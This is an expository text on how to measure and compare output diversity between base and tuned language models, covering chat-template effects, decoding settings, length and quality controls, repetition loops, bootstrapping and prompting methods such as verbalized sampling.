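A tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the user's turn and the start of the answer. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on nine tasks, giving them the same instructions with the full template and as plain text. Answers to the plain text were more diverse in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with plain text. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the lost diversity.

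Part of the extra variety without the template may come from worse answers. Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template. Its accuracy on grade-school maths was 39% when tested with the template and 24% without it. A copy tuned without any template reached 44%. On two short-story tasks, this copy had diversity scores of 0.40 and 0.39, closer to the first model's scores with the template (0.36 and 0.38) than without it (0.47 and 0.46). On those tasks, much of the apparent gain in diversity may come from prompting a model in a format it was not trained on.

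Three conditions separate these effects: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its template.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Base and tuned, both with plain text | The effect of tuning on the response to the same input |
| Tuned with plain text and tuned with its template | The effect of the format |
| Base with plain text and tuned with its template | The combined difference that users experience |

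### Fix the number of answers and the decoding settings

A fair comparison uses the same number of answers per prompt from each model, because some diversity measures depend on sample size. If a model can give only five different answers, distinct answers make up at most 63% of 8 samples (5 of 8) and 16% of 32 samples (5 of 32). The Vendi Score also depends on sample size, since it cannot exceed the number of answers. The average distance between pairs of answers has the same expected value for any number of answers, but is less precise with few.

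A fair comparison includes one run with the same decoding settings for both models and one with each developer's recommended settings. Matched settings isolate the difference between the models, while recommended settings show what users are likely to get. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although the recommended settings for the base model are 1.0 and 0.7. The matched settings lowered the base model's semantic diversity by 11% on average and its variety of wording by 18%. The 11% loss is small compared with the 62% drop in semantic diversity after the reasoning model's instruction tuning, so the choice of settings cannot explain that drop.

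The maximum answer length also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) stopped every answer at 100 tokens, while Karouzos and colleagues allowed 32,768. A low limit cuts off long answers, but under a high one, a base model that fails to stop can produce pages of repetition. The results should include how many answers from each model reached the limit.

### Clean both sets of answers by the same rules

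Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues deleted this reasoning before computing any score, so the scores reflected only the final answers. The variety of the reasoning would have to be measured separately.

Stock phrases can also distort the comparison. A tuned model may open every answer with "Certainly! Here is" and close with an offer of more help, while a base model may add website menus or advertisements. Formatting marks can also be counted as words. Researchers should write the cleaning rules before looking at the scores, apply them to both models, and keep the uncleaned text. If the two models differ only before cleaning, the difference is in their boilerplate. This is worth reporting because users see the boilerplate, but it does not show that the ideas became more alike.

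### Control for length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated the link between answer length and RLHF, a form of preference tuning. Cheng and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute longer answers to people's tendency to rate them higher. When Proskurina and colleagues asked three base models and their tuned versions to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions, every tuned model wrote longer explanations than its base on all three question sets. But longer answers are not inevitable. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models, like common diversity measures, can favour shorter outputs.

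Longer answers can make output diversity seem to collapse when it hasn't. Under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.7, lengthening an answer from 100 to 300 words lowers its raw type-token ratio (TTR) by 28%.

Answer length can also affect semantic measures, because an embedding has the same size however long the answer is. Cheng and colleagues found that semantic diversity generally fell as answers got longer. In *Spokes* (2026), which is about choosing varied training data, texts selected with an embedding-based Vendi Score averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random selection.

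Karouzos and colleagues checked for an effect of length by comparing tasks. Answers to maths problems and to trick questions had similar average lengths (137 and 142 words) but very different semantic diversity (0.13 and 0.26). Length therefore does not explain the differences between tasks, but it may still contribute to the difference between base and tuned models on the same task.

To address this, Proskurina and colleagues kept, for each question, only explanations that supported an answer both models agreed on. They then paired explanations of similar length and cut the longer one in each pair to the length of the shorter. The table shows how tuning changed two scores, before and after this matching, on a set of common-sense questions. The first score is the percentage of distinct two-word sequences across five explanations combined. The second is 100 minus self-BLEU, so a fall means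 the explanations became more alike.

| Model | Distinct sequences, all answers | Distinct sequences, matched | Difference between explanations, all answers | Difference between explanations, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.4 | −0.1 | −8.0 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.1 | +5.0 | −8.8 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2 | +5.3 | −4.1 | −1.2 |

Qwen's apparent loss of distinct sequences disappeared after matching. The explanations from all three models still became more alike, but less so than in the unmatched scores. Differences in length may not explain the whole change, because matching also removed some questions and all the explanations for other answers.

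#### Truncation or random sampling

Cutting every answer to the length of the shortest is easy, but keeps only the openings, which are often the most formulaic part. Suppose a tuned model writes 200 words, of which 20 are a stock passage, and the base model writes 50 words. The position of the stock passage determines how much of it remains:

| Position of the stock passage | Share of the text after truncation to 50 words | Average share of a random 50-word sample |
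|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 40% | 10% |
| End of the answer | 0% | 10% |

Truncation makes a model with stock openings look more repetitive than it is, and it cuts off stock endings. Random sampling gives every word the same chance of being included, and HD-D calculates the expected result of this sampling exactly.

Random words don't form phrases or sentences, so they are useless for n-grams, grammar or embeddings. For these measures, a researcher can take 50 consecutive words from a random position in each answer, compute the score, and average over many repetitions. The match is still imperfect, because a run from the middle of an answer can start mid-sentence and may cover less of the subject than a complete base answer of the same length.

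A difference in diversity needs no correction for length if it is the opposite of what length alone would produce. Shaib and colleagues looked for such cases, in which a model wrote less than the others and still had lower diversity. On one set of news articles, Flan-T5's summaries averaged 21 words, the shortest of six models, yet had the lowest HD-D and MATTR. By the same reasoning, a tuned model that writes longer answers than its base model and still has a higher TTR uses more varied words.

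A fair comparison should also include scores for whole answers, because tuning changes their length. Cheng and colleagues found that tuning lowered the effective number of choices per token in Gemma-3-12B's stories by 72%. But the entropy summed over all the tokens in a story rose by 29%, because the tuned model's stories tended to be longer.

Regression is an alternative to matching. Cheng and colleagues modelled semantic diversity as a function of tuning, length, task and entropy per token, and found that tuned models were less diverse when the other factors were equal. However, a direct estimate of the effect of tuning should leave out entropy, because tuning lowers entropy per token and holding it constant removes part of the effect.

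### Control for quality

Much of a base model's variety may come from bad answers. *Know Thy Reasoner* found that base models' incorrect reasoning was more diverse than their correct reasoning. Shypula and colleagues therefore proposed effective semantic diversity, which counts different meanings only among outputs that meet a quality standard.

They first applied it to computer programs, since a computer can check both quality and meaning. They rewrote 108 competition problems as open-ended tasks that described the input, such as rows of four numbers, but not what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value for every test input. Two valid programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on every test. The score is

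$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among valid programs}}{\text{number of programs}}.$$

Suppose two models each generate 32 programs. The first produces 8 valid programs with 6 different meanings, and the second produces 30 valid programs with 9 different meanings. Their scores are 6/32 = 0.19 and 9/32 = 0.28. The second model provides more usable variety, although its valid programs repeat each other much more.

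For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories $a$ and $b$ is

$$V(a) \times V(b) \times \big(1 - \text{Sim}(a,b)\big),$$

where $V$ is quality. Two completely different stories of quality 0.5 therefore contribute 0.25 instead of 1.

The table gives their story scores, out of 100, for models built on Llama 3.1 8B with no examples in the prompt:

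| Model | Quality | Diversity regardless of quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

Including quality in the measure reverses the ranking of the base model and the Tülu models, but Meta's tuned model scores below the base model with or without it.

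Over all their pairs of base and tuned models, Shypula and colleagues report that the tuned models' stories were much less diverse when quality was ignored, but had much higher effective diversity. They found the same for programs. They also report that preference-tuned models have higher effective diversity than instruction-tuned ones, but the story scores for Tülu 3 8B do not follow this pattern. Averaged over three prompt designs, the instruction-tuned version scores 19.4 and the later versions score between 18.8 and 19.3.

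The reversal also depends on how heavily the formula penalizes low quality. It multiplies the two quality ratings in each pair, so a model with a third of the quality gets about a ninth of the weight. If we weighted each pair by its average quality instead, the base model and the final Tülu model would roughly tie, at about 22 or 23 points. It is safer to report the share of acceptable answers, the diversity among acceptable answers and the combined score separately. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models' valid programs had more duplicates than those of instruction-tuned models, a difference that can't be seen in the combined score.

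Their paper also includes a pairwise formula for programs that counts a valid and an invalid program as different. This is harmless when all the programs are valid, as they were in the case the formula was needed for. If it were applied to everything a model writes, a model that wrote one valid program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while a model that wrote the valid program 32 times would score 0.

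Ordinary text needs separate ratings for relevance and fluency. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable scheme, in which GPT-4o mini gives up to 50 points for following the instruction and up to 50 for clarity, fluency and grammar. Separate scores help distinguish likely digressions (fluent but low in relevance) from likely garbled text (relevant but low in fluency). The scheme does not penalize refusals, so they need a separate count. An automatic judge may also give higher scores to the style of tuned models, so people who do not know which model wrote each answer should check a sample.

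### Deal with loops and digressions

Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. For example, an invented answer might start with 60 different words and then repeat the last ten until it reaches 240 words. HD-D with $n = 42$ is 1.00 for the first 60 words and 0.44 for the whole answer. A tuned model with an ordinary score of 0.83 would look much richer than this base model if we kept the loop, but slightly poorer if we removed it.

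Loops make the wording of an answer more repetitive, but sixteen loops about sixteen different things still have very different embeddings. If a base model loops often, tuning could therefore appear to have enriched the vocabulary and narrowed the range of meanings, even if the base model's normal answers were no poorer in vocabulary than the tuned model's.

Repetition loops may have affected the story-writing result from Karouzos and colleagues, in which variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after tuning while semantic diversity fell. Their wording score averages the variety of sequences of one to five tokens. In normal prose, nearly all five-token sequences are different, so 0.23 is hard to explain without heavy verbatim repetition. The base model's stories differed widely in meaning, which suggests that the repetition was mostly within individual stories. Some of the rise in wording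 variety may therefore have come from the tuned model no longer looping, rather than from a richer vocabulary.

To find loops, flag any answer in which the same eight-word sequence occurs three or more times, then read a sample of the flagged answers, since poems and songs repeat lines on purpose. Report how many of each model's answers contain loops, and compute the scores twice, once on the full answers and once with each looping answer cut at the start of its first loop.

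Digressions have the opposite effect on semantic scores. A base model may answer the question and then write a new question or drift to another subject, as in the earlier example about the president in 2006. This increases the distance between answers without adding any usable ideas. A fair comparison needs a stopping rule that is set in advance and applied to both models, such as cutting the text where a new question or title begins. Researchers can then use the relevance rating to remove answers that were off topic from the start.

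### A plan with 200 prompts

Suppose we choose 200 prompts, 50 each for stories, brainstorming, advice and contested questions. With 16 answers per prompt, each of the three format conditions produces 3,200 answers. Running all three conditions at both matched and recommended settings produces 19,200 answers in total.

1. Test the prompts and cleaning rules on 20 other prompts. Then fix the rules, the quality threshold and the main measure before generating the real answers.
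2. For each condition, record the average length and the shares of answers that loop, refuse, go off topic or reach the length limit.
3. For within-answer diversity, compute HD-D with $n$ = 42, 80 and 120 on answers of at least 120 words, and report how many answers are too short. Using three sizes shows whether the ranking depends on $n$.
4. For per-prompt diversity, take a random run of 120 words from each of the 16 answers and join them into a pool of 1,920 words. Compute HD-D with $n$ = 400, 800 and 1,600. Use the separate runs for self-BLEU, average embedding distance and the Vendi Score. Repeat with new runs and average the results.
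5. Repeat the scores on acceptable answers only, with eight from each model for every prompt. Report how many prompts have fewer than eight, because dropping them leaves the prompts that the base model finds easiest.

The next step is to estimate the uncertainty in the average difference between the two models' scores. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's on each prompt gives 200 differences. A bootstrap draws 200 of these at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval.

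The bootstrap should resample prompts rather than individual answers because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose the average difference in embedding distance across 200 prompts is −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between prompts. The standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{200} = 0.011$, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to −0.04. Treating all 3,200 answers as independent and dividing by $\sqrt{3200}$ would make the interval four times too narrow. For the same reason, extra prompts usually improve precision more than extra answers per prompt.

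Cheng and colleagues used this kind of bootstrap with 100 prompts. They estimated that the total entropy of stories rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and by 2% for Qwen3-8B, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Only the Gemma increase is clearly different from zero. The standard errors account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models, so a claim about tuning in general needs evidence from several model families.

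Finally, a fair comparison includes each difference in both its original units and standard deviations. In the example, the difference of −0.06 is 0.4 standard deviations. A standardized effect can mislead on its own, because a tiny difference looks large if it hardly varies. In the story experiment by Shypula and colleagues, instruction tuning raised lexical diversity by 2.5 standard deviations. But nearly all the models scored between 96 and 99 out of 100, and the Llama 3.1 8B base model gained only two points without examples.

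Some patterns in the results suggest a fault in the comparison:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raw TTR falls after tuning but HD-D does not | The tuned model writes longer answers |
| The models change places as $n$ increases | They differ in how they use common and rare words, so neither is richer overall |
| Answers look more alike after truncation but not in random runs | The tuned model uses stock openings |
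| The gap shrinks when the tuned model gets plain text | The chat template causes part of it, or the plain prompt produces worse answers |
| The tuned model's vocabulary is richer only before loops are removed | The base model repeats itself |
| The base model loses most of its extra semantic diversity after the relevance check | Its variety came mainly from digressions |
| The standardized effect is large but the raw difference is tiny | The difference is consistent but may not matter in practice |

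## What decoding settings change and what they leave alone

Decoding settings, such as temperature, change how a model samples its words and can be adjusted without retraining. In experiments, they have a large effect on vocabulary and repetition within an answer, but a much smaller one on how many different ideas a model offers. This suggests that cautious settings are not the only reason tuned models give similar answers, and that raising the temperature would not be enough to fix the problem.

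### One next-word distribution under each setting

Suppose a story has reached the words "The lighthouse keeper opened the", and a model gives six possible next words the probabilities in the second column below. "Tuesday" stands for the many words that make no sense there. The remaining columns give the probabilities under each setting, in percent. For the last column, suppose "door" has already appeared twice in the story.

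| Word | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Min-p, 0.1 | Presence penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 50 | 78.1 | 32.2 | 59.5 | 54.3 | 51.0 | 26.9 |
| window | 20 | 12.5 | 20.3 | 23.8 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 29.2 |
| letter | 14 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| hatch | 8 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| logbook | 6 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
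| Tuesday | 2 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next word, while a temperature of 2 takes its square root. Both then rescale the results to sum to 1, and neither changes how the words rank by probability.

The next three settings remove words and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely words, whatever their probabilities. Top-p keeps the most likely words until their total probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the first three words add up to 84% and the fourth brings the total to 92%, so four remain. Min-p drops every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. If that fraction is a tenth and the top word has 50%, the cutoff is 5%, so "logbook" stays.

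Penalties act on logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities in proportion to $e^{\text{logit}}$. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time it has appeared. If "door" has a 50% probability and has already appeared twice, a presence penalty of 1 multiplies its weight by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and lowers its probability to 26.9%. A frequency penalty of 1 subtracts 2 from its logit and lowers its probability to 11.9%.

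A repetition penalty usually divides a positive logit instead, so its effect depends on how large the logit is. If "door" has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.05 reduces that to 19.05 and the word's share to 28%. A penalty of 1.3 reduces the share to 1%.

Truncation can make sensible words impossible to generate. With $k=3$, the model can never write that this keeper opened a logbook. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) proposes a test for such losses, which feeds a model human-written text and checks at each step whether truncation would have kept the writer's next token. A rare word made of several subword tokens passes only if truncation keeps every one of them.

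### From greedy search to nucleus sampling

Early systems mostly looked for the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Both suit translation, where the source sentence limits what can come next.

Greedy decoding and beam search fail badly in open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this with GPT-2 Large in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method and counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. They also computed perplexity, which is higher for text that is less probable under the model.

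| Method | Passages ending in a loop | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.3% | 0.31 | 12.4 |
| Greedy | 73.7% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.9% | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.9% | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.4% | 0.32 | 13.1 |
| Unmodified sampling | 0.2% | 0.28 | 22.7 |

Loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Unmodified sampling avoided loops but drifted into nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the nonsense to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but have a significant combined probability. If unsuitable words have a combined probability of 2% at each step, as "Tuesday" does above, a 200-word passage has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

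Their solution was top-p, which they named nucleus sampling. A fixed $k$ keeps too many candidates where only one word fits and too few where hundreds do, whereas top-p varies the number of candidates with the context. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could truly occur in that context.

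GPT-2 had no instruction or preference tuning, so cautious decoding can make text repetitive by itself.

### Vocabulary inside an answer

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* used the base model Llama-3.2-3B to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts at each of 37 decoding settings. The table includes three measures of word variety. The hapax share is the percentage of distinct words that occur exactly once, and Simpson's index is the chance that two randomly drawn words match.

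| Setting | MTLD | Hapax share | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 95 | 34.9% | 0.66% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 30.6% | 0.96% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121 | 38.1% | 0.57% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 38.9% | 0.22% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 32.5% | 0.02% |
| Top-p 0.5 | 29 | 30.8% | 0.95% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 84 | 36.4% | 0.67% |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 38.2% | 0.31% |
| Repetition penalty 1.15 | 3,020 | 34.9% | 0.06% |

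Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 quadrupled MTLD, a bigger change than most differences between models. Researchers who compare the vocabulary of two models at different temperatures may therefore be measuring the effect of temperature.

The highest scores come from broken text, with grammatical errors and sudden changes of language. An MTLD of 15,265 also far exceeds the length of the texts, which averaged 443 tokens. This can happen when the type-token ratio never falls to 0.72 and the score depends entirely on the leftover segment. For example, a 400-word text with 396 types completes only 0.036 of a segment and scores 11,200.

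The hapax share is also misleading because it stayed between 30% and 39% at all 37 settings, and its closest match to human text came from a repetition penalty of 1.15, a setting far outside the human range on the other two measures. Repetition penalties probably do so much damage partly because they apply to every token already used, including "the" and the comma, which any long text needs repeatedly.

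Guo and colleagues varied the temperature of six instruction-tuned models as they continued story prompts. Lexical diversity rose with temperature, and the stories became only slightly less relevant to their prompts. Grammatical diversity fluctuated for most models and fell for two, OLMo and Falcon, which were trained on far fewer words than the others. Semantic diversity showed no consistent trend.

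That last result is weaker than it looks because it comes from measuring diversity across prompts. Stories about different things already differ in meaning, so raising the temperature can add little difference. When Tevet and Berant sampled ten responses to the same prompt, the responses moved farther apart in embedding space as the temperature rose, though some of that distance may have come from incoherence.

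In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT about 500 essay prompts and questions at many settings. Lexical diversity rose roughly in proportion to the presence penalty, and the text remained valid throughout that penalty's range, but it broke down at high temperatures and high frequency penalties. They calculated two of their four diversity measures, Guiraud's $R$ and a version of Maas's formula, on the pooled answers in each category, and those scores may partly reflect length, but they calculated the other two, MATTR and MTLD, on each answer.

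Martínez and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the presence penalty as increasing the likelihood of "new topics". But the penalty applies only to tokens already in the current text. When a user asks for a joke in a fresh conversation, the penalty doesn't make the model any less likely to repeat the joke it told last time. A presence penalty can therefore raise within-answer diversity without changing per-prompt diversity.

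### Whether hotter sampling restores what tuning removed

Tuning can change which words are more likely than others, and temperature cannot reverse that. If "logbook" is less likely than "Tuesday" in a tuned model, raising the temperature will never make it more likely than "Tuesday". By contrast, if tuning had only squared the base model's probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does, a temperature of 2 would restore them exactly.

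Strong preferences are a problem even when the model ranks its options in the right order. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye,". All three continue with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". Suppose the model gave "Elara" a probability of 99% and another name 1%. Reducing those odds to 3 to 1 would take a temperature of about 4.2. At that temperature, the model would choose "Tuesday" as the thing the lighthouse keeper opens 11% of the time, and a real vocabulary has thousands of words that fit as badly. The same temperature applies to the few choices that determine a plot and to the hundreds that only have to be grammatical.

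In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible by comparison with reference texts, from recall, the share of the reference texts' range that the model covers. They prove, for a simplified model of language, that recall eventually falls as temperature rises, because higher temperatures move probability to words that are not valid in the context. Only a few words are valid at most steps. They estimate that in programming problems, fewer than 0.1% of tokens account for 90% of the probability.

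Their experiments with tuned Llama 3.1 models were consistent with this. They tested the models on competition programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, and measured recall as the increase in the chance of getting a correct program when a model made 100 attempts instead of one. Raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before recall began to fall. The pattern was the same for stories.

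Verine and colleagues had more success with changes to training. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of each observed word with equal weight. One of their alternatives multiplies the weight by $Q^{-0.4}$, where $Q$ is the probability the model already gives the word. A word at 1% counts 6.3 times as much as under ordinary training, and a word at 50% counts 1.3 times as much. Another method largely ignores words that are already likely enough. It raised a small Olmo model's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6 with no real loss of precision. For Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0, but precision fell from 77 to 60. These experiments show that raising the temperature adds little coverage, but because none of them compares a tuned model with its own base, they don't measure how much of the loss from tuning a higher temperature could reverse.

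Base models have the same trade-off between variety and coherence. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature for three Llama 3.1 models on their open-ended programming tasks, the base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs were valid. The number of different valid programs fell when the temperature was too low or too high.

Selective sampling tries to use a high temperature only where it is unlikely to reduce accuracy. In one maths problem from *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), the model's solution reaches "So the cleats cost". The most likely next number, 20, leads to the correct answer, while 30 leads to a wrong one. The paper defines the sampling risk at each position as the accuracy lost by sampling the next token instead of taking the most likely one, with greedy decoding from there on. A small classifier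 learns to predict this risk from the model's internal activations. At risky positions the program takes the most likely token, and elsewhere it samples at a high temperature.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 25 solutions per problem, and combined accuracy and diversity over a range of temperatures into one score:

| Method | Grade-school maths | Variant with altered names and numbers | Pre-algebra |
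|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Troshin and colleagues found that none of the ordinary truncation methods was clearly best, and most lose about the same amount of accuracy for a given gain in diversity. Selective sampling did better, but their diversity measure counts distinct word sequences in correct solutions, so the solutions may differ more in wording without using more varied methods. Training the classifier that selective sampling relies on also requires problems with checkable answers, which requests for stories or advice don't have.

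More recent work has returned to training. *PRISM* (2026) argues that data and learned weights also reduce diversity, and trains models to produce varied answers on demand. On maths and programming tasks, these models kept their diversity during later reinforcement learning, while diversity collapsed in models that started from standard instruction tuning.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Asking a model to be creative has very little effect on diversity. When Guo and colleagues added "and be as creative as possible" to their story prompt, all three kinds of diversity barely changed.

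Asking for several answers at once works better, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. In verbalized sampling, the user also asks for the probability of each answer, for example by requesting five jokes with their probabilities. The user can also ask for unlikely answers, such as ones with probabilities below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text, and they are not the ones the program uses to draw tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model's most typical response to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, while its most typical response to a request for a distribution resembles the range it learned in pretraining.

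They collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time, and found that embedding-based diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. The advantage on poems held at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
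| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Only poems and stories gained much from the probabilities.

Average distance can overstate how much any list increases diversity. If a model gave the same five unrelated jokes on all six requests, the 30 answers would still have an average distance of 0.83. Counting distinct answers avoids this problem. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used this method on simple questions with many valid answers, and compared a plain request for all the answers with one that also asked for probabilities. After 100 answers, Llama 8B had covered 92% of the valid answers with the plain request and 94% with probabilities. GPT-4o had covered 93% and 87%. On such questions, asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities.

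Thinking before answering also helps, though the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions by each method, trained smaller models on the questions, and tested those models on other maths problems. Average accuracy was 30.6% with directly requested questions, 33.7% when the model reasoned first, 34.3% with lists, 36.1% with verbalized sampling, and 36.9% with reasoning and verbalized sampling combined. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* found that varying the language in which a model reasons also raised the limit on diversity.

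Long lists lower the quality of each answer. Plain lists and basic verbalized sampling both reduced quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones did.

### How much belongs to settings and how much to weights

Decoding settings account for much of the variation in vocabulary and repetition inside an answer, but for far less of the similarity between answers. In the Olmo 3 comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, more cautious settings reduced the base model's semantic diversity far less than instruction tuning did at identical settings. The loss from tuning must therefore come from the weights, or from how the tuned weights respond to the prompt.

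Verbalized sampling helps separate those two possibilities. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tülu 3 70B and its base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference optimization, the tuned model scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, using the same weights. Changing the prompt therefore recovered more than half of the lost diversity. Tuning had made those poems very unlikely in response to an ordinary request without erasing them from the model. The remaining gap of about 15 points could come from a permanent loss, a limit of the prompt, or off-topic text from the base model.

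## Does tuning shrink vocabulary and grammar?

Tuning appears to narrow the range of sentence structures a model uses, but it has no consistent effect on vocabulary, and in one large test on stories it widened vocabulary. Published results disagree less than they seem to, because some researchers counted words while others counted classes of words, and many compared tuned models with people instead of with base models.

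### Tuned models compared with their own base models

Guo and colleagues compared story continuations from the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tuned versions had higher lexical diversity but lower syntactic and semantic diversity, with the larger drop in syntactic diversity.

Their lexical score is the share of distinct sequences among 40,000 random ones, averaged over sequences of one, two and three words. Sampling limits the effect of both loops and length. With 10,000 prompts, the sample includes about four sequences per story. If a story only repeated a ten-word loop, four random draws from it would still give 3.4 distinct sequences on average. The higher score after tuning therefore mostly reflects less repetition of words and phrases across stories, not fewer loops within them.

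Guo and colleagues could also test the tuning stages separately for one of the six models, OLMo. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed any of the three scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity, which they suggest may reflect the example texts used at each stage. Lexical diversity had already been rising through nearly all of pretraining, while syntactic diversity levelled off early. Kirk and colleagues had found that preference optimization reduced lexical diversity, and Guo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different tasks used in the two studies. They also warn against extending their results beyond stories.

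Explanations of multiple-choice answers give a less clear result for vocabulary. Proskurina and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on three question sets, giving nine comparisons. The share of distinct two-word sequences across five explanations fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Explanations of the same answer became more alike in all nine, as measured by self-BLEU. Length may explain some of the six falls. Explanation lengths were matched on one question set, and the only fall on that set nearly disappeared after matching.

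*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) provides other evidence that tuning narrows style. It compares generated texts with human ones on six dimensions, each combining word and grammar features that tend to occur together in particular kinds of writing. A base model, Llama 3.1, matched human text best. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on some texts, which all scored nearly the same on two of the dimensions. Refusals or other stock replies could explain this similarity, so the scores are weak evidence about the grammar of the model's normal answers.

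### A contrary result from news writing

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer tuned models have lower syntactic diversity than older base models, and that lexical diversity falls even more. The second finding appears to contradict Guo and colleagues.

Each model received the headline and first three words of a *New York Times* article and wrote the rest of the opening paragraph. The older group was made up of base models from 2023, namely four sizes of LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The newer models were all instruction-tuned and included three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, a later Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. The newspaper's own opening paragraphs were about equally diverse in both periods, so the difference between the models does not come from a change in news writing.

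#### Words and classes of words

Gude and colleagues used the English Resource Grammar instead of counting different words. This computer grammar assigns every word in a sentence to a class based on its grammatical behavior. It has about 1,400 classes, called lexical types, for about 44,000 dictionary entries. For example, "law" belongs to one class in "the law" and to another in "there is a law that...", where a clause completes it.

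A text can have many different words and few classes, or the reverse. Two invented nine-word texts show this with ordinary classes such as noun, verb and pronoun:

| | Otters ate trout. Badgers dug tunnels. Herons built nests. | Can we go? Yes, we can, and we will. |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 9 | 6 |
| Word classes | 2 | 5 |
| Shannon entropy of the classes | 0.64 | 1.46 |

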